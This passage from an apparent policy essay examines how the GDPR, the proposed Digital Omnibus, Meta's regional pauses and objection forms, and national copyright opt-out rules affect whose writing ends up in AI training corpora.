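Critics argue that European lawmakers designed the rights for records about people. A bank keeps a file on each customer and can show it, correct it or delete it. A corpus has no such files, and a model contains numbers adjusted by training on billions of documents, not the documents themselves. Hamburg's data-protection authority accepted much of this argument in a discussion paper of July 2024. It held that large language models do not store personal data, so people can direct requests at what goes into a model and what comes out, but not at the model itself. Critics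 also object that retraining a large model because of one blog post about a neighbour would be enormously expensive and would make almost no difference to anyone else.

The EDPB rejected the claim that models never contain personal data. Some models can reproduce passages from their training text, and in the EDPB's view a developer has to demonstrate that its own model does not. The GDPR already makes allowances for cost, such as permitting general notices and letting developers say that they cannot find a person, and the CNIL lets developers weigh the expense of retraining. But the regulators do not accept that a developer can avoid its duties by building a dataset that cannot be searched. The CNIL asks developers to plan for requests when they design the system.

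The critics have a strong case about finished models, where removal is expensive and its success is hard to verify, but a much weaker one about the corpus. Developers already discard most of the documents they collect, so they could easily discard one more on request, although finding it is difficult.

### What could skew the mix

Individual requests are the most visible way the GDPR could change a training corpus. No developer appears to publish how many erasure requests or objections to training it receives from each country. Publishing such counts is possible, since Google reports by country how many requests it receives to remove search results under European privacy law.

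Suppose a multilingual corpus contains 10 billion documents, and .de pages make up 4.37% of them, as in Common Crawl. That is about 437 million documents. If each successful request removed 20 of them, a figure chosen only for illustration, withdrawing 1% of the .de pages would take about 220,000 successful requests, or one for every 380 people in Germany. If nobody else withdrew anything, the .de share would fall from 4.37% to 4.33%. That many requests would be remarkable, given how hard it is for people to learn that a developer has their data, and the effect on the corpus would still be hard to detect.

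Removing contact details, and sometimes names, affects many more documents but very little text in each. Because these filters apply to pages from every country, they have little effect on any country's share of the training text. They may reduce what a model knows about individuals, especially if they remove names. The open projects have published some totals, but no breakdown by the author's country.

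Excluding sensitive sources can remove far more text. The CNIL's examples of sites to leave out by default include health forums, genealogy sites and social networks used mainly by minors. A developer that follows this advice loses patients' explanations of symptoms and treatments as well as the details that identify them. This could reduce how much of a country's text comes from people who are ill or young, with little change in the country's share of the training data. C4's word list had a similar side effect on African American English. Nobody seems to have measured how much text developers exclude as sensitive because of the GDPR, or whose it is.

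The EDPB and the CNIL also treat respect for robots.txt as a safeguard for personal data, so a developer that wants to rely on legitimate interest has a reason to obey the file even on pages where copyright is not at issue. If the company that hosts the Lyon blog blocks AI crawlers, the neighbour gets the result he wanted without having to ask, and the blogger's writing is left out of the corpus even if she would object.

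Finally, developers may leave out European text because they are unsure what the law permits. The best-known example is Meta, which for a time kept Europeans' posts out of its training data. For web text, a cautious developer could exclude whole domain endings. In the hypothetical corpus above, dropping .de would remove as many documents as 22 million successful requests. None of the open projects described earlier has such a filter, and commercial developers don't publish enough to rule one out. The Data Protection Commission describes a voluntary supervision process through which it influences products before they process any data or reach the European market. A company may drop a source at that stage, in which case the text never enters its corpus or appears in any record of deletions.

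Among these possible causes, published counts exist only for the general filters for personal data, and those counts do not show who wrote the text. The two causes that could have the greatest effect, the exclusion of whole sources and legal caution, depend on companies' decisions rather than on how many Europeans object.

### The Digital Omnibus

The law behind these decisions may soon change. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. Its Article 88c would have written into the GDPR that companies may rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI. Companies would still have had to pass the balancing test. People would have gained an unconditional right to object, so they would not have had to give reasons and developers could not have refused.

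The Council, which represents the member states, took most of a year to agree on a response. The EDPB and the EU's own data-protection supervisor had supported the new article on condition that it included safeguards, but by April 2026 the member states opposed it outright (Agence Europe, 2026). A draft of 21 May again proposed that AI might rely on legitimate interest (Tar and Newman, *AI systems may rely on 'legitimate interest,' EU simplification package draft says*, 2026). In September, a leaked draft by Ireland, which holds the Council's presidency, contained a new Article 88bis on the subject. ETUCE, the European federation of teachers' unions, objected in *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026) that the draft had dropped several of the Commission's safeguards, including those on transparency and the right to object.

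Ambassadors of the member states agreed the Council's position, a 179-page text, on 21 October 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). The table compares Cornelißen's summary of the position's main points on AI training with present law and the Commission's proposal.

| | GDPR today | Commission, November 2025 | Council, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
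| Ground for training | Legitimate interest, case by case; no mention of AI | Legitimate interest, with AI named in the law | Legitimate interest, with AI named in the law |
| Right to object | Article 21: the person gives reasons, and the company may refuse on compelling grounds | Unconditional | Article 21 |
| Sensitive data | Banned unless an exception applies | New exception for AI, with duties to avoid and remove such data | Exception only for data that enter incidentally; the developer must delete what it finds or, if it can't, keep it out of outputs |

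Cornelißen writes that the Council's right to object would apply to all processing for AI, whatever its legal ground, whereas Article 21 now covers only certain grounds. The Vienna privacy group noyb, however, argues that the reference to Article 21 adds nothing, because the article would apply anyway. Both readings lead to the same result for scraped text, since developers use it under legitimate interest, which Article 21 already covers. The neighbour would keep his current conditional right and would not get the stronger one that the Commission proposed.

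The Council would also add a rule on pseudonymised data, in which codes or other substitutes replace the details that identify people. Such data would not count as personal for a recipient who cannot work out who the people are. A developer that bought forum posts with the names replaced might then have no GDPR obligations to the people who wrote them. This would be harder to argue for public text, because anyone can search for a distinctive sentence and find the original page.

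Supporters mostly argue that the changes would cut costs and make the law more certain. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that Thomas Byrne, Ireland's minister for European affairs, said the changes would lower compliance costs and help competitiveness and innovation. Denmark had complained in June that without Article 88c it was hard to see any real simplification for AI, according to the Council of the EU's *Comments on the Presidency revised compromise text* (2026). Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) also urged lawmakers to adopt the article. The argument has some force, because companies already rely on this legal ground to train models, and a clear rule would spare them years of litigation over whether they can.

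In *AI* (2026), noyb calls the Council's position a "digital expropriation". It says the law would automatically assume that a company's interest prevails, even over people who have never been its customers and for posts they wrote decades ago. It expects the largest American companies to gain most, because European firms have less data and less capital. noyb's claim that training would automatically become lawful goes further than Cornelißen's account, in which the company still has to weigh its interest against the person's. But noyb is more convincing about how that weighing would work in practice, because once the law names AI training as a legitimate interest, a regulator will find it harder to conclude that a particular developer's interest is outweighed.

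Some people outside campaign groups also oppose the change. *Compliance experts warn EU AI proposal could weaken data privacy* (Kitson, 2026) reports that 64% of 114 compliance professionals surveyed in Irish financial services opposed it and 20% supported it. However, they work to protect customers' records, and few are likely to build language models. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, but they were not necessarily opposing AI training. Germany objected mainly over trade secrets, and noyb counts the country among the supporters of the AI provision.

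If the Council's version became law, it would probably increase the amount of European text in training corpora, because developers would have less reason for legal caution and individuals would find it no easier to object than they do now. The Commission's version could have added text by reassuring developers, but also removed some by preventing them from refusing objections.

The European Parliament has not yet adopted its position, and it cannot begin negotiations with the Council until it does. Its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to Rijo. In early October, Ströbele Romero (2026) wrote in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that the camps were still far apart. Rudl expects a position in February 2027. The present GDPR applies until the two institutions agree on a text, so the neighbour in Lyon still has to give his reasons.

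## Social media posts: one service, different rules by country

A social media company knows which account wrote each post, and usually which country the account belongs to. It can therefore leave one person's posts out of its AI training data if they object, or leave out the posts of everyone in a country. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has done both in Europe.

### Meta's pause in Europe

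Meta has trained its generative models on public posts from outside Europe since it launched them, according to its *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025). In March 2024 it told Ireland's Data Protection Commission that it planned to do the same with adults' public posts in the European Economic Area (EEA), which is the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. From 22 May it sent European users 2 billion notifications and emails explaining the plan and linking to an objection form, according to ABC News' *Facebook owner Meta seeks to train AI model on European data*. Training was to start soon after 26 June, but Meta paused the plan that month after noyb complained to 11 national regulators and the Irish commission raised its own concerns.

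The Commission then asked the European Data Protection Board for its opinion on AI models and received it in December. Meta revised its plan and announced in April 2025 that it would begin training on 27 May. The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025) lists the changes Meta had made by then, including clearer notices, a longer notice period, filters to remove identifying details, and an easier objection form that worked inside the apps and in every European country. The Commission did not forbid the training, but it required Meta to report in October 2025 on how well the safeguards worked.

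Two German bodies tried to stop the training before it began. Hamburg's data-protection commissioner opened urgent proceedings to keep Germans' data out of it for at least three more months, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). The consumer organisation of North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne for an injunction.

The court refused. In the judgment, which Verbraucherzentrale NRW has published, the judges accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest in building an assistant adapted to regional habits. They thought it more likely than not that Meta needed regional posts to do this. They said scraping the web instead would intrude more on people's rights, because Meta's safeguards would not apply to the scraped text.

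The judges also considered what users could have expected. Anyone who posted publicly after 26 June 2024 should have expected AI training, because Meta had announced it. People who posted earlier had no reason to expect it, but the judges found them sufficiently protected because they could still object or make their posts private.

The court found the question of sensitive data harder. Meta's training set was certain to include such data, and the EU's Court of Justice had held in 2023 that one sensitive item can bring a whole mixed dataset under the ban on processing sensitive data. The Cologne judges reasoned that, as with search engines, the ban applies to sensitive details about third parties only once the person concerned asks for them to be removed. They argued that a literal reading would make it impossible to train generative AI on mass data in the EU, but acknowledged that the Court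 of Justice might have to settle the question in fuller proceedings.

Meta started training as planned. The ruling is final only for the urgent proceedings, so the parties can still bring a full case, as heise's *Urgent decision* notes. noyb had threatened Meta with an injunction and a class action in May 2025. The injunction is still marked "Planned" on noyb's public list of its court actions, which includes a case filed against another company in June 2026.

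### The new terms of autumn 2026

In October 2026 Meta published new terms for business accounts that covered connected websites as well as posts. If a business had connected its website to its account, the terms would have let Meta "use any content from such domains, web pages, or URLs" for purposes including AI training. A newspaper with a Facebook page could have opened its whole website to Meta this way. The right to object would have been little help to the newspaper, because the GDPR protects people, not companies.

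Journalists, artists and small businesses protested against the new terms. Meta postponed them from 30 October to 20 November, removed the word "train" and limited the uses to advertising and business products. A Norwegian court then temporarily suspended the terms in a case that 180 Norwegian media companies supported, and Britain's competition authority said it would investigate. *Everyone Everywhere Hated Meta’s New AI Training Terms. Now, They’re On Pause* (Cole, 2026) reports that Meta put the whole update on hold in early November. But the older terms remain in force, and those for advertisers already let Meta crawl advertisers' sites, including for training, according to *Meta Pauses Its Updated Business And Ad Terms Due Nov. 20* (Southern, 2026).

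### Who can refuse, and where

During the dispute over the new terms, the American journalist Samantha Cole tried to object to Meta's use of her data. In *Here's How to Object to Meta's AI Training*, Cole (2026) writes that her privacy settings showed no option to do so while her location was in the United States. When she used a VPN, a service that disguises a user's location, to appear to be in London, she could see the option, but selecting it led to an error page with the message "This form is only available to people in certain regions." The same happened when she appeared to be in Belgium. Two Instagram users who had explained how to object from the UK or EU said Meta had approved their requests.

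Cole suspects that Meta decides who can use the form based on where their account was created, and has asked the company to clarify. If she is right, an American who moves to Madrid might not be able to use the form, even though the GDPR would protect them there.

Facebook and Instagram users in most other countries can keep their posts out of training only by making them private, according to techyes' *Meta training ai models facebook instagram photo post data*, an account of an Australian Senate hearing in 2024. The Cologne judges recognised that some users might find it unreasonable to have to give up public visibility, and counted the objection form in Meta's favour because it lets users refuse training without doing so. An illustrator in Cologne can therefore show her work to strangers and still keep it out of training, which an illustrator in Chicago can't do.

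Britain has its own version of the GDPR, but Meta's pause there was eight months shorter than in the EU. In September 2024, three months after stopping, Meta announced that it would start training on British posts and offer an objection form. Which?'s *Facebook and Instagram plans to use UK posts to train AI models* reports that the UK regulator said it had not approved the plan but would monitor it. Because the laws are so similar, the longer pause in the EU was probably due more to the regulators' procedure and Meta's caution than to any difference in people's rights.

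In July 2024, Brazil's data-protection authority ordered Meta to stop training AI on Brazilians' data. It lifted the ban at the end of August, after Meta agreed to inform users and give them a simpler way to object. Comparitech, a consumer technology site, now lists Brazil, the UK and the EEA as places where users can object.

| Place | When Meta held back public posts | How a user can refuse now |
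|---|---|---|
| EU and EEA | Until 27 May 2025 | Objection form, or make posts private |
| United Kingdom | Until at least September 2024 | Objection form, or make posts private |
| Brazil | July and August 2024 | Objection form, or make posts private |
| United States and most other countries | No general pause | Make posts private |

LinkedIn also left Europeans out at first. In 2024 it was training on members' data by default in the United States but not in the EEA. On 3 November 2025 it extended the training to Europeans, who can opt out in their settings.

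X had already used European posts to train its chatbot, Grok, when the Irish regulator took it to court in August 2024. X agreed to stop using posts by EEA users that it had processed between 7 May and 1 August. This agreement covered less than three months of processing, whereas Meta and LinkedIn had held back European posts of any date. In April 2025 the regulator opened a formal inquiry into X's use of European posts to train Grok.

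### A whole region or one account at a time

When a company leaves out a region, the refusal rate for that region's posts is 100%, whatever its users would have chosen. When users object individually, the rate depends on how many object and how much they have written. Suppose, for illustration, that people in the EU wrote 10% of the public posts on Meta's services and that nobody elsewhere withheld anything. The formula for shares then gives these results.

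| EU posts withheld | EU share of the remaining posts |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| 5%, through objections | 9.5% |
| 50%, through objections | 5.3% |
| All, because Meta leaves out the region | 0% |

Meta can withhold all of the EU's posts from training with one decision, but withholding even half of them through objections would require a great many people to each fill in a form.

A pause can be temporary, though. When Meta resumed training, it used everything that adults in the EEA had posted publicly since opening their accounts, except what they had hidden or deleted and posts by people who had objected. Meta's earlier models lack these posts, but later ones can learn from almost all of them. An objection removes far less text than a pause, but it also keeps that text out of every later model.

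Other developers could not easily have collected the missing posts. The Cologne judges noted that posts in user accounts are difficult to scrape, even when search engines can find them. For the same reason, Meta's pause had little effect on other developers' training data. Meta's own models were still trained on some European writing, because Meta also uses public websites and data it licenses from other companies.

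Companies have now also agreed not to train models on private communications. The Data Protection Commission's *Statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools and AI model training* (2026), issued on 4 December, concerns AI agents that users can connect to their email or messaging accounts. The companies, which the Commission does not name, had planned to train models on what these agents extracted. The Commission told them that this would breach the GDPR. It was concerned, among other things, about people who write to a user without knowing that an agent has access to their messages. Several of the companies have also committed not to train on sensitive data, such as health records, and talks on this continue.

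The Commission does not say which countries the commitments cover. It was acting as lead regulator for the EU and EEA, and Telecompaper's *Irish privacy watchdog secures big tech pledge* describes them as applying to training in Europe. The companies may therefore train on private messages from outside Europe. If they do, their training data will leave out Europeans' private writing, even when the writers would have agreed to its use. It is also unclear whether the commitments protect messages that cross borders, such as an email from a woman in Dublin to a friend in Boston who has connected an AI agent to his inbox.

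### What an objection does not remove

Meta honours objections made at any time, but a late one affects only future training. The Hamburg Data Protection Commissioner's *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025) explains that nobody can currently remove the influence of posts from a model already trained on them. If a user objected in December 2025, Meta may already have trained on her posts for six months. Meta told the Cologne court that it would leave such data out of later training, so that what its models had learned from it would gradually fade. Later training does not change copies of a model that people have already downloaded, and noyb points out that Meta can hardly recall or update models it has released publicly, such as Llama.

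The form is easier to use than Article 21 requires, because users do not have to give reasons. They have to object separately for each account, unless the accounts are linked. People without an account can use a separate form to object to Meta's use of data about them from other sources, but Meta asks them for more detail and supporting documents.

An objection on Facebook or Instagram covers a person's account, but not posts about them on other people's accounts. If a man in Hamburg objects and his sister does not, Meta can still use the public photos of him on her account. He can ask her to object too, or to delete them. Schools, kindergartens, companies and fan pages cannot use the form, as the Cologne judges acknowledged. Pictures of children can enter the training data through those accounts or a parent's. At the Australian hearing, Meta's representative confirmed to a senator that the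 company would use public photos of his children from his account.

Organisations cannot object to the use of posts on their pages, so each objection by an individual slightly raises the share of training posts written by organisations. For example, a town football club's posts stay in the training data while those of supporters who object are left out. People who object may still supply text by talking to Meta's chatbot, because Meta trains on those conversations. The Hamburg regulator said in May 2025 that users could not object to this.

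### Who objects

Neither Meta nor the Irish regulator appears to have published the number of objections. Meta must know the number, since it has to mark the objectors' accounts. Nobody outside the company can calculate a refusal rate without a count for each country and some measure of how much the objectors had posted.

The best available evidence is a survey of what users want. In June 2025, the Gallup Institute surveyed 1,000 Meta users in Germany. Only 7% wanted Meta to train AI on their data, and 27% had not heard of the plan. noyb, which commissioned the survey, describes it as representative, but it had an interest in the result because it was considering legal action against Meta.

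These figures are weak evidence of how many people objected. To object, an unwilling user has to learn of the plan in time, find the form and submit it. Many never do all three, so the default matters a lot. A May 2026 study by the privacy company Surfshark, reported by PPC Land, found that eight of the ten most popular social platforms keep AI training on unless the user turns it off.

Many of the Germans surveyed did not remember being told. 40% of Instagram users recalled the notice in the app, and 39% of Facebook users recalled the email. noyb (2025) blames Meta for hiding the notices in a menu and giving the emails a subject line that people would ignore. The Cologne judges had found the information clear enough for an average user. Both could be right, because people can miss a clearly worded email by not opening it. Some people may also have read a notice and forgotten it.

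noyb calculates that about 68.5 million of Meta's 274 million EU users never heard of the plan. That is a quarter of them, and the survey's 27% would give 74 million. Either number assumes that users in other countries were as well informed as Germans, which one national survey cannot establish.

The answers also varied by age and sex. Among users aged 16 to 30, 21% remembered hearing from Meta, compared with 48% of those over 60. 10% of men wanted their data used, compared with 4% of women. If objections followed the same pattern, older people and women would withhold more of their posts. For example, if women and men had written equal amounts, and objections removed 20% of the women's posts and 10% of the men's, the women's share of the remaining posts would fall from 50% to about 47%. However, young people may be better at finding a privacy setting, and people who say in a survey that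 they dislike AI training may not care enough to fill in a form.

The effect of objections also depends on how much each objector has written. An artist with thousands of captioned public pictures removes far more text by objecting than a user who only reads other people's posts.

### Are Europeans worse off without their posts?

Meta argued in 2024 that Europeans would be "ill-served" by models that had not learned from Europe's culture and history. It said that without public posts, models would not accurately understand regional languages or trending topics on social media. In 2025 it added dialects, local knowledge and the ways different countries use humour and sarcasm to this list. When noyb threatened to sue, a Meta spokesperson told Brussels Signal (2025) that activists were delaying innovation and so harming European consumers and businesses.

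noyb did not dispute that European text is useful. It said Meta could ask for consent, and that if 10% of its users agreed, this would be enough to learn the EU's languages. It also pointed out that OpenAI and the French company Mistral had no access to social media data and still made better models than Meta.

These rivals' success is good evidence that a capable general assistant does not need Facebook posts. But Meta's claim was partly about informal and local language, and a model can write excellent standard German while missing a joke in Bavarian dialect. Settling the question would require training otherwise identical models with and without the European posts and testing them on such material. Neither side appears to have published such a test.

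noyb's 10% is more than the 7% of Germans who wanted their data used, although noyb expects that more people would agree if Meta made clear promises, for instance to anonymise posts. Even 7% of 274 million users is about 19 million people, surely enough to learn French or German. It may not be enough for a dialect in which only a few thousand people post publicly.

A consent rule would also change who is represented. If men and women used Meta's services in equal numbers, and exactly those who wanted their data used gave consent, women would make up 4 of every 14 contributors, or 29%. In the earlier example of uneven objections, women wrote 47% of the remaining text. A consent rule would reflect people's wishes more closely than an objection form does, but it could produce a less balanced sample of the population.

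People who object can still use Meta's chatbot, so they benefit from posts that others left in. If the model becomes worse at their kind of language, that affects everyone who writes as they do, including those who did not object. One account among 274 million makes no noticeable difference. But if a thousand people post in a dialect and 200 object, the model will learn the dialect mostly as the other 800 write it.

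## Consent and copyright rules in other countries

Meta can treat its users differently by country because it knows where they live. A developer that crawls the open web usually doesn't know where an author lives, and the author may never have heard of the developer. Copyright law then mostly determines whether she can keep her blog out of a training corpus, while privacy law determines whether the people she describes can object.

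Copyright law applies because training involves copying. A crawler saves a copy of each page, and the developer makes more copies when it filters the text and trains on it. This copying requires the copyright holder's permission unless the law contains an exception, and the exceptions differ widely between countries.

### The EU exception and its equivalents

Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive allows anyone, including companies, to copy works for text and data mining if they have lawful access to them. The directive defines text and data mining as automated analysis of digital text and data that generates information such as patterns and trends. Rightholders can opt out, and the article gives "machine-readable means" as an example for online content. They cannot opt out of a separate exception in Article 3, which covers scientific research by research organisations and cultural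 institutions such as libraries.

The directive is older than ChatGPT and does not mention language models. The EU's Court of Justice is now considering its first case about generative AI, which the Hungarian company Like Company brought against Google over articles from its news sites. Advocate General Szpunar gave the judges independent advice on 3 November in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026). He thinks the exception generally permits training (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026). But he gave this view only for completeness, and he advised the judges not to answer the questions about training because nothing showed that Google had trained on Like Company's articles. His opinion does not bind them, and they have yet to rule.

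Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EuGH-Gutachten* that, under the opinion, the exception would still not allow developers to collect text from obvious pirate sites or get around technical protection such as paywalls.

The table compares the EU exception with copyright and privacy rules elsewhere. Each row describes the rule as of the date given, and several of these countries have since considered changes.

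| Rule | Can the person refuse? | How? | Must a foreign developer obey? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Copyright** | | | |
| EU: directive of 2019, Article 4 | Yes, except for scientific research | Machine-readable opt-out | If it copies in the EU; disputed if it only sells the model there |
| Japan: Copyright Act, Article 30-4, in force 2019 | Mostly no | A technical block may help an owner who sells the data | If it copies in Japan |
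| Singapore: Copyright Act 2021, section 244 | No, if the developer has lawful access | Only by restricting access, for example with a paywall | If it copies in Singapore |
| United States: fair use, section 107 of the 1976 act; court rulings of 2025 | No right to opt out | Lawsuit, which the author may lose | If it copies in the US |
| United Kingdom: 1988 act, section 29A, added 2014 | Yes, for commercial training | No action needed, since the developer needs a licence | If it copies in the UK |
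| India: Copyright Act 1957, section 52 | Unsettled; no specific exception for training | Lawsuit | Unsettled |
| **Personal data** | | | |
| Brazil: data-protection law, in force 2020 | Only if the use breaks the law, when it does not rest on consent | Request to the company or complaint to the regulator | If it serves people in Brazil or collects the data there |
| India: Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023; rules of November 2025, with an 18-month wait for the main duties | Not for data people made public themselves | For other data, by withholding or withdrawing consent | If it offers goods or services in India |
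| South Korea: privacy act as amended in 2023 | Yes, with exceptions | Request to suspend the use | If it serves people in South Korea |
| Japan: privacy act as in force from April 2023 | In limited cases, such as misuse or likely harm | Request to the company, for data in searchable form | If it serves people in Japan |
| California: consumer privacy act as amended from 2023 | Not for most public information | No request available for such information | If it does business in California and is large enough |

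### When an author's refusal counts

In the EU, a company may copy a blog for training until the blogger opts out. In Japan, an objection has little effect. Article 30-4 of Japan's Copyright Act allows data analysis if its purpose isn't for anyone to enjoy the work's expression and it does not unreasonably harm the owner's interests. Under March 2024 guidance from Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs, a statement of refusal does not by itself remove this exception. But bypassing a robots.txt block can count against the developer if the owner evidently plans to sell the material as a database for analysis, so a newspaper with a paid archive has some protection that a hobby blogger lacks. Singapore goes further than Japan by voiding contract terms that forbid such analysis.

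In the UK, by contrast, the copyright exception covers only non-commercial research, so a company that trains a commercial model there needs permission even from authors who have never said anything about AI. In December 2024 the government proposed an exception with an opt-out, similar to the EU's. Many artists and publishers opposed the proposal.

American authors can sue, but courts don't have to enforce an opt-out. Courts decide whether a use is fair by weighing its purpose, the nature of the work, how much the developer copied and the effect on the work's market. In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled that Anthropic's and Meta's training on books was fair use. But the Anthropic judge held that the company had no right to build a library from pirated copies, and the Meta judge stressed that authors with better evidence of market harm might win.

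In December 2025, an Indian government committee proposed a compulsory licence for AI training. Developers would pay royalties, but authors could not withhold their work, so no writing would be excluded because its author refused.

In *The Battle for Data*, a Meta-funded policy brief, Biga (2026) argues that countries with restrictive rules forfeit the chance to develop AI that understands their own culture and language. He considers the EU's opt-out a reasonable compromise that gives up some economic growth. His warning applies best to domestic developers, who must follow domestic law when they copy text. A foreign developer can train on the same public text in its own country. Strict copyright rules may therefore affect where companies build models more than whose writing they use.

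### Public personal data

Privacy laws differ most in how they treat information that is already public. If a blogger in Lyon wrote about her own illness and her neighbour's, the GDPR would give each of them rights over their own details.

India's act excludes personal data that people have made public themselves, so it would not protect the blogger's account of her own illness. That exclusion would not apply to the neighbour, who published nothing. The act has no general legitimate-interest ground, so a developer would need his consent or one of a few listed justifications, such as the exemption for research. As written, the act would give him a stronger right than he has in France, where he has to object and give his reasons.

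California's act excludes information that people have made public or have given to someone else without restricting it to a particular audience. If the neighbour told the blogger about his illness without asking her to keep it private, the act probably gives him no right either.

In *How Yesterday's Web-Crawling Policies Will Shape Tomorrow's AI Leadership*, Castro favours the American approach. He writes that developers in the United States generally face no legal restrictions on crawling public websites, whereas Italy fined a company €60,000 in 2023 for compiling a telephone directory from them. He wants the EU to state clearly that developers may crawl the public web for training, even when pages contain personal data. He argues, plausibly, that uncertainty deters developers. But he also notes that many companies already avoid sites that mainly hold personal information, because it is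 of little use for training, so a more permissive law might change little for those sites.

### Which country's law applies

The copyright law that applies is usually that of the country where the copying happens. If a developer crawls and trains outside the EU, the law of the country where it does so governs the copies, even if the developer later sells the model in Europe, as Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright, the AI Act and extraterritoriality* explains. Google argued along these lines in the Like Company case. It accepted that Hungarian law applied, because Like Company sought protection in Hungary, but said that this law could not cover training done elsewhere, according to TechnoLlama's *An end to the input output dichotomy in AI copyright*.

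In Britain, the photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the maker of an image generator, but dropped its claim about training because it lacked evidence that the training had taken place in the UK. In November 2025, the High Court rejected Getty's other argument, that the model itself was an infringing copy, because the model did not store the pictures. British photographers' strong right against training in Britain therefore did not protect them from training abroad.

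Other rights depend on where the rightholder is based. The publisher Like Company relies on a right for press publishers that only those established in an EU member state have (Rijo, 2026, *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*). A Tokyo newspaper with no EU establishment could not use it. However, the right covers only online uses of articles, and the Advocate General does not consider training to be an online use.

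A law can also apply to a company because of where it sells its product. The privacy laws in the table mostly work this way, so a foreign developer is more likely to have to obey another country's privacy law than its copyright law. The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to copyright opt-outs. Since August 2025, Article 53 has required providers of general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, to have a policy for identifying and respecting opt-outs made under the 2019 directive. Providers that breach this duty risk fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Kneschke vs. LAION*.

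The dispute is over models trained outside the EU. Recital 106, part of the act's explanatory introduction, implies that providers must respect the opt-outs wherever they train. MLex's *If EU copyright and AI rules conflict over territoriality* (2025) explains that a developer could otherwise gain an advantage by training where copyright rules are looser and then selling the model in Europe.

In *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality*, Quintais (2025) sees a conflict between this market-based rule and copyright law, which governs training in the country where it occurs. On a "minimalist" reading, copying in Virginia never falls under the directive, so a European opt-out has no legal effect on it. On a "maximalist" reading, the duty applies to every model sold in the EU. Supporters of the minimalist reading can point out that a recital helps to interpret a law but cannot create a duty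 on its own.

The strongest argument for the broad reading is that the EU often sets conditions for products sold on its market, including on how companies make them abroad. It could likewise require AI companies to respect opt-outs without treating training in Virginia as copyright infringement. Regulators could then fine companies that ignore opt-outs, but a blogger could not claim damages under EU copyright law for the copying in Virginia. The Like Company judgment may leave the dispute open, because Szpunar discusses training abroad only among the questions he calls hypothetical.

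### What counts as machine-readable

Even where EU law clearly applies, an author has to opt out in an acceptable form. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) compares how five member states put the opt-out rule into national law. German law accepts an opt-out for online works only if it is machine-readable. Polish law also requires metadata. Slovak law sets no particular form, but courts have to interpret it in line with the directive.

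In the leading case, the photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a German non-profit that built a free dataset of 5.85 billion pairs of images and descriptions. LAION had downloaded one of his pictures from an image agency's website to check whether it matched its description. The site's terms of use, written in ordinary language, prohibited automated downloading. The Hamburg regional court rejected Kneschke's claim in 2024, but suggested that such terms might count as machine-readable.

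The Higher Regional Court in Hamburg dismissed Kneschke's appeal on 10 December 2025. It held that an opt-out in ordinary language did not meet the machine-readability standard in 2021, when LAION made the copy, according to Bird & Bird's *Higher Regional Court Hamburg Confirms AI Training was Permitted (Kneschke v. LAION)*. Open Future's *LAION Round 2* (2025) calls it the first substantive ruling on machine-readable opt-outs in the context of AI. The court did not require a particular technology, but it listed robots.txt among the forms under discussion. It also accepted that an agency's opt-out could count as the photographer's.

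The date matters because software has improved, so the same sentence on a website could have been invalid in 2021 and be valid in 2026. In 2021 a crawler could not reliably interpret a paragraph of legal terms, but a language model can now do so for little money. According to Cornelißen, the Advocate General takes a similar view, that robots.txt is a suitable form and that terms of use may be enough if current crawlers reliably interpret them.

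Courts elsewhere have differed on what counts as a valid objection to data mining, though not in cases about AI training. Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2* reports that in October 2025 a Danish court accepted a ban stated in a publicly accessible web policy. In 2024, an Amsterdam court required objections to be in a form that automated systems could detect and process in practice. According to Lawenda, it also found a robots.txt file insufficient because the file excluded only certain AI crawlers. A Budapest appeal court, by contrast, treated robots.txt as a valid objection in a case about a search engine.

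The Amsterdam ruling could affect many sites that block crawlers by name. *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, a survey of about 500 publishers by the news-industry standards body IPTC, found that 14% of those that block GPTBot do not block Anthropic's ClaudeBot. Under the Amsterdam approach, these publishers may have no valid opt-out against Anthropic.

Kneschke would have lost even with a valid opt-out, because the Hamburg court also accepted that LAION was doing scientific research. According to heise online's *AI Training*, rightholders cannot opt out of the research exception. A non-profit can therefore include opted-out works in a research dataset. A company that later trains on that dataset makes new copies, so it needs its own legal basis and has to check the opt-outs again, which it may fail to do.

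Germany's Federal Court of Justice heard Kneschke's further appeal on 3 September 2026, according to dpa-AFX's *Streit um KI-Datensatz* (2026). It will rule on 17 December, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026).

### One recipe blog in three countries

Suppose three women, one each in Germany, Japan and the United States, publish similar recipe blogs. Each blog has a story about the writer's grandmother's plum cake, photographs and a list of ingredients. Each uses robots.txt to block the crawler of a developer that collects text and trains its model in Virginia.

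Copyright protects the stories and photographs published with a recipe but not a plain list of ingredients. A writer who opts out of AI training therefore cannot stop a model from learning the recipe from someone else's description.

American law governs the copying of all three blogs because it takes place in Virginia. The German and Japanese bloggers can sue there, but like the American blogger, they have to overcome the fair-use defence. Copyright law would then not skew the training data towards any of the three countries. If the developer crawled the German blog from servers in Frankfurt, German law would govern those copies, and the opt-out could make them unlawful.

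To see how much the choice of law could matter, suppose each country supplies a third of the recipe text, 20% of each country's text carries an opt-out, and the developer honors opt-outs only when the law requires it.

| Law that decides | Opt-outs the developer must obey | German share afterwards | Japanese and American shares, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of copying: Virginia | None | 33.3% | 33.3% |
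| Author's home country | German | 28.6% | 35.7% |
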